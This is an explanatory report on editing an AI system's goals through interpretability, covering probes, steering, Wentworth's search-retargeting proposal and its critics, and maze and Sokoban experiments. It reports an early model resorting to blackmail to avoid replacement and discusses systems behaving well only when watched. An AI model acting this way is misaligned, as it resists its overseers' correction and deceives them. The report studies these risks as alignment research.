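# Retargeting an AI system's internal search, and whether goal-editing tools serve misuse as easily as alignment

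## What does it mean to change an AI system's goal from the inside?

Goal editing means changing what an AI system pursues by changing the numbers inside it. The idea comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Developers could use goal editing to correct a system that has learned the wrong goal, but someone else could use it to give a harmless system a harmful goal.

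### Weights and activations

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the stored numbers, often many billions, that determine what it computes from an input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing that input.

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer uses its weights to transform them and mix in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

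A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, while its activations depend on the input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape of possible behaviours and the activations to the path the model takes through it for a given input.

Training sets a network's weights. An algorithm measures how far the network's outputs fall short of some target, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes a goal into the weights by hand or labels where one ends up, so anyone who wants to know a network's goal must infer it from behaviour or look for it inside the network.

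### Reading a network's activations

The simplest tool for looking inside an AI system is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the system's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through Gemini, saved the activation vector x for each token at a middle layer, and fitted the classifier to those vectors. In the most basic version, the classifier is a single vector w. For each token, the probe multiplies w and x entry by entry and adds up the products. It then averages these sums over all tokens and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold.

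Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The team's best probes did about as well as separate language models at the same monitoring, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and Google has put probes of this kind into the public version of Gemini. But they are fragile, and probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Geometrically, an activation vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, w is a direction in that space, and the score measures how far the point lies along that direction. The claim that networks store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all of them are. Goal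 editing with directions needs only the weak version, provided that the goal is one of the features represented this way.

In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), for example, researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model and extracted the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion. They then gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. As the dose rose towards lethal levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, so the patterns probably don't just track emotional vocabulary.

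A probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the output. When the Anthropic team added an emotion pattern to the model's activations while it processed a task description, the model's preference for that task shifted, and patterns for pleasant emotions raised it.

Researchers still disagree about what such a direction represents. Networks represent many more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can therefore pick up other things that happened to occur alongside the intended concept. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, arguing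 that directions reflect how the model distributes probability over possible answers and match a human concept only as far as the researcher's labels line up with that distribution. If so, a direction labelled "honesty" might represent something else that accompanied honesty in the examples, and an edit along it would change the wrong thing.

### What counts as a goal

People readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, and this description predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal mechanism. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, start from this example and contrast it with the view of some philosophers that a real goal requires an internal representation of the goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make a similar point with a bottle cap. The cap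 keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't working towards that result. Its designer was the one who searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water.

The internal sense of "goal" is the one that matters for goal editing, because there must be something inside the system to edit. A bottle cap has nothing of that kind. Here a goal is whatever inside a system makes it steer towards one kind of outcome across many situations. This definition is deliberately loose about form, so a goal might be one stored item or something the network works out afresh at each step. Sen Sharma and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a state counts as a goal only if it exists before the action starts, allows different means in different circumstances, and lasts while the action is under way.

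Behaviour alone does not always reveal the goal behind it. Suppose a colleague walks to the same café every morning. She may go for the coffee or to chat with the barista, and her walk looks the same either way. An observer might find out which on the barista's day off.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the same ambiguity in a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour fit "go right", but it also fit "go to the tall wall at the end", and it took further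 experiments to show that "go right" was the more likely explanation.

One can still doubt that the agent had a goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that nobody can yet show conclusively that such cases involve a learned goal, and that a wrong goal is often hard to tell from a lack of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) tries to address the second problem by defining the term to include only cases where the system was capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

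Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to language models that act as agents. As with the game agent, a failure may come from inability. A worse problem is that a system with a bad goal could behave well during a test if doing so served that goal. Watching it for longer would not help if it behaved well whenever anyone was watching, and this is the main argument for looking inside the system.

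### Outer and inner alignment

The CoinRun agent went wrong even though its designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. Hubinger and colleagues introduced two terms that help identify where such a failure occurs. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal for a system, which in machine learning usually means finding a training target that matches what the designers want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to have the chosen goal.

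The CoinRun agent's behavior is a failure of inner alignment. It would have been a failure of outer alignment if the designers had wanted the agent to explore each level thoroughly but rewarded it only for getting the coin. In that case, even an agent that pursued the coin flawlessly would have shown the failure. Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem specifically for learned optimizers, which are networks that run their own internal search for actions that score well on some objective. Others apply the distinction more loosely to any trained system with a goal, and this report uses that broader sense.

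Goal editing aims to solve the inner problem. In its most ambitious form, which the researcher John Wentworth set out in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, developers would directly set the target of a system's internal search. Wentworth claims that this would eliminate the inner problem completely, but grants that someone would still have to solve the outer problem of choosing the target.

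### Four ways to change what a system pursues

The methods a person can use depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets a user send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which also lets them inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. Grey-box access falls in between. A model's owner normally has white-box access. A company that deploys another firm's model typically has the logs and prompts but not the weights, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). Owners have reason to be careful about sharing more, because even outside evaluators who receive activations might use them to reconstruct parts of the model, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*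 (2026) warns. Developers who publish their weights give everyone white-box access.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | The input | Black-box | While the instruction remains in the text that the model is processing |
| Retraining | Many or all weights | White-box, or a retraining service that the owner offers | Until someone retrains the model or restores the old weights |
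| Activation steering | Activations | White-box, while the model runs | While the operator keeps intervening |
| Model editing | A few chosen weights | White-box | Until someone changes those weights again or restores the old ones |

Instructing a model is the easiest method, and it works for everyday purposes such as getting a summary. But the instruction competes with whatever goals the model learned in training, and results can vary with the wording. The instruction is also easy to undo, because the next person to write the instructions can ask for something else.

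Retraining, called fine-tuning when it starts from a finished model, changes the system more deeply. Its weakness is that the trainer chooses the examples but doesn't control what the model learns from them. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate-speak. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. Goodfire reports that blocking the part of each update that points along the "pirate" directions doesn't prevent this, because the model picks up the same habit in another way. The company says it has other algorithms that can preserve the improvement in arithmetic without the pirate-speak. It has a commercial interest in that claim, and it describes the example as a toy.

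In activation steering, an operator finds a direction that represents a concept and adds a vector along it to the model's activations as it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Ostermann and colleagues give steering good ratings for targeting a specific behaviour and for being easy to switch off, and give fine-tuning poor ratings for both. They base these ratings on their reading of earlier work and call them indicative rather than definitive. They also warn that steering one attribute can disturb others that overlap with it, and that it might bypass safe behaviour learned in training.

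Model editing makes a small, deliberate change to a model's weights. The editor first identifies which weights matter for a behaviour and then changes those, whereas in retraining, the training algorithm determines which weights change. Anyone can copy and run the edited weights like any others, without extra machinery, but any mistake in the edit is copied too.

Any of the four methods may change a model without changing its goal. If a steered model talks constantly about weddings, that shows only that it has a new topic. Evidence of a new goal would be that the model pursues weddings by different means in different circumstances, including when it meets obstacles.

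### Who benefits

A tool has dual use when the same capability serves beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's technique for strengthening emotion patterns inside a model already fits this definition. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company, learned that it was about to be replaced, and found compromising information about the executive responsible. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered that rate, and strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised it. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail, and desperation is not a goal, but the researchers produced both results with the same technique and changed only the pattern they strengthened.

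A precise tool for setting goals would have the same property to a greater degree, since it would take the goal as an input. Poor inner alignment is currently an obstacle for everyone. A person who tries to train a system towards a harmful goal runs the same risk as the CoinRun team of ending up with an agent that pursues something else. Reliable goal editing would remove that obstacle for developers and attackers alike. The benefit to attackers might matter less than it seems, because they may be content with crude harmful behaviour that doesn't require a precise goal, and they may never get white-box access to the most capable models.

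## How is retargeting the search supposed to work?

Wentworth noticed that other researchers would describe a complicated alignment scheme and then add that it would work much better with good interpretability tools. He asked what developers could do with such tools alone. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he proposed that they could find the AI's internal search and aim it at a goal of their choice.

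### Two assumptions and three steps

The proposal depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that different learners, human and artificial, represent the world with largely the same concepts. If this is true, a capable AI system will probably have learned a concept that would make a good target. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, and corrigibility, which roughly means willingness to accept correction. He also assumes training produces a learned optimizer with a general-purpose search inside it, which is an open empirical question.

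Given both assumptions, developers would take three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the internal search.
3. Make the search work towards that concept, by rewiring it or by setting the input from which it reads its goal.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes retargeting in programming terms. The system's search compares plans by calling a component that scores how desirable outcomes are. Developers would redirect those calls to the system's own representation of what the user values.

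### Why different minds might share concepts

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box, which he uses again in *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly posts on research strategy. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about any particular molecule. But the collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, these numbers contain everything that helps to predict the motion of the gas, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have reason to describe it with them, almost regardless of how their minds work.

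The targets that matter for alignment are harder cases than a gas. A commenter on the same post objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how the human mind is built, so an AI built differently might not find them natural. This is a serious problem if the target is "human values", but it seems less serious for "what the user intends", which any AI that works for people has a practical reason to model. Wentworth similarly guessed in 2022 that a system's concepts were more likely to be able to express user intention, or imitation of humans, than human values.

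### What counts as a general-purpose search

Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. It covers only planning, so gathering information and carrying out the plan are separate abilities. The process doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which would be computationally infeasible.

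Wentworth spelled this out because many readers had imagined a cruder process that generates complete plans and throws away the bad ones. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic pointed out that a model can't compare 10^100 plans if it can perform only 10^15 arithmetic operations. Wentworth replied that efficient search doesn't work that way in people or in software. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might notice that her calendar is nearly full, find a free hour, and then pick whichever shop is closest to where she'll be. She considers the exact route and the space in the car only after she has settled the time and place.

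"Find a free hour first" is a heuristic, a shortcut that tells a search where to look. Heuristics are a potential problem for retargeting, because a system whose shortcuts all serve one goal may be lost when someone gives it another. Wentworth's answer is that a search can generate new heuristics as it needs them. The best-understood method is constraint relaxation:

- Ignore most of the constraints on the problem.
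- Solve the easier problem that remains.
- Use that solution to decide where to look for a solution to the full problem, and bring the other constraints back in.

If a maze had no walls, for example, the shortest path would be a straight line, and its length is easy to calculate from any point. A search can use that length to decide which corridors to explore first, and the same calculation works for any destination.

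Wentworth also argues that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. A person who is short of time benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether she is planning a holiday, a meeting or a workout. Physics and her bank balance also constrain her in the same way whatever her goal. If Wentworth is right, much of what a system learns about planning would still be useful after someone changed its goal.

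### A route planner on a grid

A small example shows when changing a goal works and when it doesn't. A route planner moves on an empty five-by-five grid, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts at (0,0), the bottom-left corner, and its goal is (4,4), the top-right corner. A developer overwrites the goal with (4,0), the bottom-right corner.

Suppose the planner uses A*, a search algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest value of f = g + h next, where g is the number of steps from the start to that cell and h is an estimate of the number of steps from there to the goal. The planner computes h by relaxation, which here means ignoring any walls, so the estimate for a cell (x, y) with the new goal is h = (4 − x) + y. Every cell in the bottom row then has f = 4, and every cell in the row above has f = 6. The planner explores only the bottom row and walks straight to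 (4,0) in four steps. The developer has retargeted the search by changing one stored number, the goal's y-coordinate, from 4 to 0.

Another planner might not search at all. It stores a table of each cell's distance to the old goal, and it keeps stepping to a neighbouring cell with a shorter distance until there isn't one.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
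| y = 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y = 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| y = 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| y = 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Overwriting the goal doesn't affect this planner, because it never reads the goal. It starts on an 8, follows the falling numbers and stops at (4,4) after eight steps, as before. To send it elsewhere, the developer would have to recalculate the table. One of the 70 shortest routes to (4,4) passes through (4,0), so seeing the planner there partway through a run wouldn't show that the edit had worked.

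In a mixed case, an A* planner might check whether it has arrived at the new goal but still take h from the old table. Then g = x + y and h = 8 − x − y, so f = 8 for every cell on the grid. The heuristic no longer favours any cell over another, and the planner may explore all 25 cells, instead of five, before it reaches (4,0). The extra search takes almost no time on a grid this small, but in a realistic problem with an enormous number of options, a search with a useless heuristic might never finish.

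Wentworth's critic pointed out in the comments that a developer retargeting an A* search has to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and that the best heuristics may be very specialised. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Someone who wanted Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible, instead of winning, could reuse its search procedure, but not its methods for judging whether a move is likely to win or its table of solved endgames. Constraint relaxation answers this objection only if the heuristics it generates are nearly as good as specialised ones. Wentworth thinks that systems general enough to pose the greatest risks can't rely mainly on specialised tricks. The commenter replied that even a fully general system can be far better at some tasks than at others, as humans are.

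### Changing only the outermost goal

A search often solves a problem by calling itself on smaller problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with Sacramento as a temporary goal. Wentworth sees this as a reason to expect retargetable searches in trained networks. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and one procedure that accepts many goals is more compact than a separate procedure for each.

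An edit has to leave these temporary goals alone. If a wall with a single gap runs down the middle of the grid, the planner reaches (4,0) by first calling itself with the gap as a temporary goal. If the developer had forced (4,0) into every call, this inner call would have the same problem to solve as the outer one, and the planner would never find a route to the gap. Wentworth therefore wants to change only the "outermost call", his term for the one that starts the whole search and doesn't serve any larger goal.

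This works only if the system has an outermost call. The critic accepted that a trained system could be organised this way, but expected search to play a minor part in systems tuned to their training tasks.

People are a test case for retargeting, since they can plan for almost any job they are given. Wentworth thinks that someone who understood a brain well enough, and could edit it, could fix a person's search on one target. The person would then pursue that target single-mindedly, quite unlike normal human behaviour. A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan* disagrees. He thinks it plausible that, after a century or so of research, an edit could get a person to work on a maths problem for ten minutes. But he doubts that a small edit could give someone a new lifelong aim, because values are spread messily across a mind and no single part of it holds an ultimate goal. Another commenter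 replies that he can plan for imaginary goals almost as well as for his real ones, so his planning ability must be largely separate from his goals, at least over short periods.

These two comments are compatible. Wentworth's proposal requires that a mind contain a retargetable search and that a single setting control what the mind as a whole pursues. A mind's ability to plan for goals that aren't its own shows that it contains such a search, but not that it has such a setting.

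### What the proposal would solve

Wentworth claims that retargeting eliminates the inner alignment problem because developers set the goal themselves, whatever goal training produced. He thinks other proposals tend to move the hard part of alignment from one place to another, whereas this one removes a hard part and leaves the others easy to see. He also likes its simplicity, since it doesn't pit AI systems that nobody understands against each other. But retargeting eliminates the problem only if the edit reaches everything that determines what the system pursues. If some of its behaviour comes from something like the stored table, the old goal will persist there.

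Wentworth concedes several gaps besides the outer problem of choosing the target. The system may have no ready-made concept for the target, so developers would have to build it from concepts the system does have. They would need experiments to find out which targets they can express this way. They would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search is only partly formed, so that a misaligned system doesn't emerge first. Wentworth doesn't think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where he expects a slightly wrong target to be disastrous.

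He is less worried about what happens if his assumptions are false. Without natural abstractions, interpretability might fail altogether, which would hurt many other alignment schemes too. And a system without a general-purpose search might not be very dangerous.

The critic thinks this understates the advantage of the rival schemes, because they can use weak tools. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. Even if the debaters could make credible claims only about which neurons were active, one might be able to show that its opponent was thinking about making a pathogen. Retargeting cannot use such weak tools, because it needs to identify the whole search and the right concept. The critic seems right, and this makes retargeting risky to rely on while interpretability is immature.

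### Finding the right concept

The 2023 edition of Wentworth's *The Plan* concentrates on the problem of concepts. Researchers usually decide in advance on a network's basic units of meaning, such as single neurons or directions in activation space, and then find that many of these units respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks the researchers have guessed the wrong units, while some people conclude that networks are too complicated to understand. He wants a theory that identifies the right units.

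Even with the right units, developers would need a reliable translation between the network's concepts and human ones. A plain-English label isn't enough, because it may not match what the network represents. Wentworth would prefer a mathematical description of the human concepts as well, since he thinks robust engineering depends on one.

Retargeting also raises the question of what a concept refers to. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. Yet her preference is about "the tree" as it appears in her mental picture of the world. An AI's goal would likewise involve concepts in its internal model, and Wentworth says that nobody has a general method for connecting such concepts to things in the outside world.

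A good match may also stop being good as the system learns, which is called the pointer resolution problem. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of the target may be vague. Suppose a small child who thinks whales are fish promises to protect "the fish". When she later learns that whales are mammals, her promise could cover all the animals she originally had in mind or only the ones that biologists call fish, and nothing in the promise settles which. Similarly, a retargeted system could behave well for a while and then, as it learned finer distinctions, pursue a version of the target that nobody intended.

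Developers can only point the search at concepts the system already has, so its current understanding limits how good the target can be, even if the developers have a precise definition of their own. One possible remedy is to build retargeting into training, perhaps by making the choice of target part of the reward. The system would then have to develop a sharper concept of the target as it became more capable. But developers would need a good definition from the start, since training towards a vague or slightly wrong one is risky.

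### Building the search by hand

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modeled on the human brain, describes a version in which programmers build the search themselves, so nobody has to find it. His version uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses actions according to how highly it values those results. A part of the system called the critic assigns the values. Developers would let the system learn about the world, find the concept they want in its model, and manually set the critic to give that concept a very high value. They could also set low or neutral values for other concepts.

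Byrnes's approach removes the assumption that a search emerges in training, but keeps the reliance on finding a good concept. In a comment on Wentworth's proposal, he lists several open problems:

- Developers have to decide which concepts should receive which values.
- The system will meet situations that a concept doesn't clearly cover, and will create some of them through its own inventive plans.
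- A young system has to get safely through the period before it has learned the relevant concepts.
- Concepts about the system's own intentions may be especially hard to find. To find the concept of a dog, researchers can show the system pictures of dogs and see what responds, but no picture shows it its own intentions.

He doesn't claim to have solved these. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), he writes that he has no strong reason to believe the plan would or wouldn't lead to a good future, meaning one much better than today's world but not necessarily the best possible. He later studied how innate human drives such as compassion might work in the brain. According to *My AGI safety research* (2025), he then spent 2025 directly applying what he had learned to the alignment problem.

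### Selecting a goal from what a system knows

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, treats Wentworth's and Byrnes's plans as examples of a wider approach. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), he contrasts this approach with reinforcement learning, where developers reward behaviour they like and hope this produces the right goal. He proposes letting a system learn about the world by any effective method and then selecting one of its learned concepts as its goal.

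Herd compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. A person could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but it might think they were about charity. If the person could read the alien's mind, she could wait until it thought of something close to kindness and signal that this was what she meant. If they shared a language, she could also explain it in words.

One advantage he sees is that the goal can draw on richer knowledge. A system that learns by prediction compares its predictions with everything that happened, while a reward only measures how good the outcome was. Prediction should therefore produce more detailed concepts for developers to choose from.

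Herd's third example is an agent built around a language model, which receives its goal as a written instruction. Developers can give this instruction without interpretability tools. Like Wentworth's proposal, this approach uses concepts the system already has. But it is instruction rather than goal editing, since Wentworth's proposal is meant to set an internal goal directly.

The approach assumes that developers can pause training after the system has learned useful concepts but before it becomes dangerous. Herd thinks this is likely because learning in deep networks has been relatively predictable so far. He acknowledges that developers might select the wrong concept, and that a concept's meaning can change if any part of the network keeps learning. He therefore expects them to keep direct control and favour a modest goal, roughly "do what I mean, and check with me".

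The contrast with reinforcement learning may also be less sharp than Herd suggests. Commenters pointed out that reinforcement learning might also work by selecting among concepts a model already has. If so, the advantage of Herd's approach would be that developers choose the concept deliberately.

### Wentworth's view since then

Wentworth wrote in *The Plan* on 31 December 2025 that his plan had changed little over the past few years. He still wants to develop a theory of agency and abstraction, use it to make interpretability reliable, look through an AI's concepts for a good target, and retarget the search to that target. He presents this as a median plan among many possible ones. He works mainly on natural abstraction because he thinks most of the other plans depend on it too.

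He and his colleague David Lorell have made most of their progress on which concepts the world itself makes natural. Their main result concerns natural latents, which are information that an observer can learn from each of many separate parts of a system, and that accounts for what the observer can learn about one part from another. The temperature of a gas is a rough example, because an observer can learn it from any small region. The theory describes what information a natural concept should contain, but much less about how a mind would represent it.

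Developers would need to know that form to find the target inside a network. Wentworth describes this side of the problem as "wide open". He and Lorell would like to train networks of different designs on data from the physical world, look for structures that recur, and work out general laws for how concepts become part of a network. They have some mathematical tools that might help, but none that answers the central question. Some commenters are more pessimistic, and one argues that the theory so far covers only extremely simple cases and that real concepts are too varied for a single formula.

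Even if the problem of concepts were solved, the problem of the search would remain. In the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth says retargeting depends on training reliably producing general-purpose search. If it doesn't, he thinks the theory would still be worth having because it would make interpretability much more powerful.

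## Do trained networks contain a search that can be retargeted?

Nobody has shown that training reliably produces a general-purpose search. Researchers have found something close to a search inside small networks that play puzzle games, and they can usually change the plans it produces. There is much less evidence that anyone can change the goal of those plans.

### Why training might produce a search

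Wentworth's case builds on Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimizers. One reason to expect training to produce them is that a search can replace much memorised behaviour. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, gives the example of chess openings. A program that searches through the consequences of each move could in theory find the same openings as a thick book of them, and would be much shorter.

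Wentworth's point about temporary goals explains why such a search might accept many targets. The essay adds that training can improve separate parts more easily, because a change to a self-contained part only has to preserve its connections to the rest of the network. Most changes break something when every part depends on every other.

But there are reasons to doubt that this happens in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A short program can take a long time to run, but a transformer does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Information passes through its layers once, so the number of layers limits how many steps a search can take in sequence. The layers also have separate weights, so to evaluate positions at five successive steps of a search, a network would have to learn the evaluation five times, in different places. This weakens the argument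 from compactness, because a search program isn't short if the network needs a separate copy of it for every step.

A language model can partly avoid this limit by writing out its reasoning, because it then runs again with that text as input. The limit is also looser for networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly, and the most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from these networks.

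### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubts that the systems people worry about will contain a retargetable search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he calls the idea that they will a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He gives it a low probability because people know little about how intelligence works and the arguments for the claim seem weak to him.

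His other reason is efficiency. A model might well compare ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best. But most of the work would be in coming up with those plans, so changing how the model chooses among them might not change much. For example, if a travel agent only ever suggests beach resorts, a customer who asks for the most mountainous suggestion instead of the warmest may get a hillier resort, but it will still be on a beach.

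Another commenter noted that AlphaGo, the Go program, avoids much of this work. It chooses among legal moves, all of which matter to the game, so it never has to consider the muscle movements needed to place a stone. The commenter still considers retargetable search worth looking for, because comparing many proposals improves the result once the proposals are reasonably good. For unfamiliar problems that come without a list of useful moves, breaking the problem into parts may also be the best way to find good proposals.

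Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the whole system is a search with a single goal. Shah saw no reason for training to keep such a search general, since heuristics specific to that goal would make it faster. In the other, the search is a tool inside a larger system, and another part of the system chooses its problems. This search might well be general, but the hard part would be aligning the component that chooses the problems.

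Wentworth said he meant roughly the second system, except that the search would formulate many of the smaller problems itself. Shah asked what the developers would then replace. If they could cut out the part that sets the problems and install a fixed goal without crippling the system, why hadn't training already installed a fixed goal, such as getting reward? Wentworth answered that developers would fix only the outermost call. On this view, training might have installed a fixed goal at the top, and developers would overwrite that goal.

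Shah accepted that training could produce a network organised this way. He saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on such a network, and he agreed that his efficiency argument didn't clearly apply to it. But he expected more problems to appear once someone filled in the details, such as where the system keeps its concepts. The disagreement about whether training actually produces such networks remains.

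### The chess-engine objection

The commenter who brought up Stockfish had a related worry, which is easier to see with the parts of a search laid out. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, list four things that a search algorithm needs:

- a way to represent states, such as chess positions
- a model of which states each action leads to
- a heuristic that decides which states to explore next
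- a value function that decides which plan to choose at the end

In Stockfish, the first two depend only on the rules of chess, but the other two are designed for winning. Recent versions use a trained network to evaluate positions, so changing the goal would require training a new network.

The commenter expects the same problem with AI systems in general. Even if a system had a concept of human values, it would still have to learn to estimate how its actions affect them in the long run. Specialised heuristics also tend to make a system many times faster, so a system without them may fall far behind. The commenter compares random sorting with an efficient algorithm. Shuffling a list of ten names until it is in alphabetical order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort, a standard sorting method, needs about 25 comparisons.

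This matters more if retargeted systems face competition. Another commenter agreed that a retargeted system would be worse at its new goal than at its old one, just as people are better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. But he thought it could still be good enough, because people with such good interpretability tools could probably retarget every AI system that mattered. The first commenter thought even moderate competition would be a serious problem, because the efficiency gap could be as large as the one between modern deep learning and earlier methods.

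So the objection mostly concerns how capable a system would be after retargeting, which is a problem for anyone who retargets one, whatever goal they choose. A search would be worth finding even if nobody could usefully retarget it. A third commenter suggested that developers could read its target and, if it was the wrong one, restart training with changes and check again. They could do this without being able to edit the goal.

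### A network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) believed they were the first to locate a goal representation inside a network that chooses actions. The team behind the CoinRun agent had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

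The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a fork and had to choose whether to head for the cheese. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the walking distance. The network therefore seems to respond to how close the cheese is in a straight line, even when walls make the route to it long.

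The maze network seems to have at least two goals, and the maze's layout affects which one prevails. This complicates retargeting, which needs a single setting that controls what the whole system pursues.

Next, the researchers looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers picked out, by eye, 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test them, they copied the activations of these channels from a run on one maze into a run on another. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they seem to carry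 some other information too.

The researchers then tried writing a location into the network by setting one activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct route to the chosen square. Across all the open squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

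Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Some squares were much harder to target than others, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

Mini and colleagues describe this as retargeting the network, and by their measure it is, but the edit is closer to giving the agent false information than a new goal. If a shop assistant moves the "milk" sign to the bread aisle, shoppers who want milk will walk to the bread, but they still want milk. An edit to the agent's goal would make it look for something other than cheese, wherever that was. The experiment also leaves open whether the network searches, because it identifies where the network represents the cheese's location but not the process that turns this location into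 a route.

### How a Sokoban network plans

The process is clearer in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. Acting without planning is risky because the agent can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the level unsolvable.

The networks use a design called DRC. It has three layers that each keep a memory shaped like the board, and it runs through them three times before every move. Its training is model-free, meaning the developers reward good play but don't build in a search or a model of what each move does, so any planning has to be learned.

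There were early signs that trained networks contain a search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, confirmed an earlier finding that a DRC network solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. They also found that the network sometimes paced in circles before making a move it couldn't undo, and that its internal plans changed 60% faster while it did this.

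*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to read such plans. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network built several paths at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path turned out to be blocked, a longer one often replaced it.

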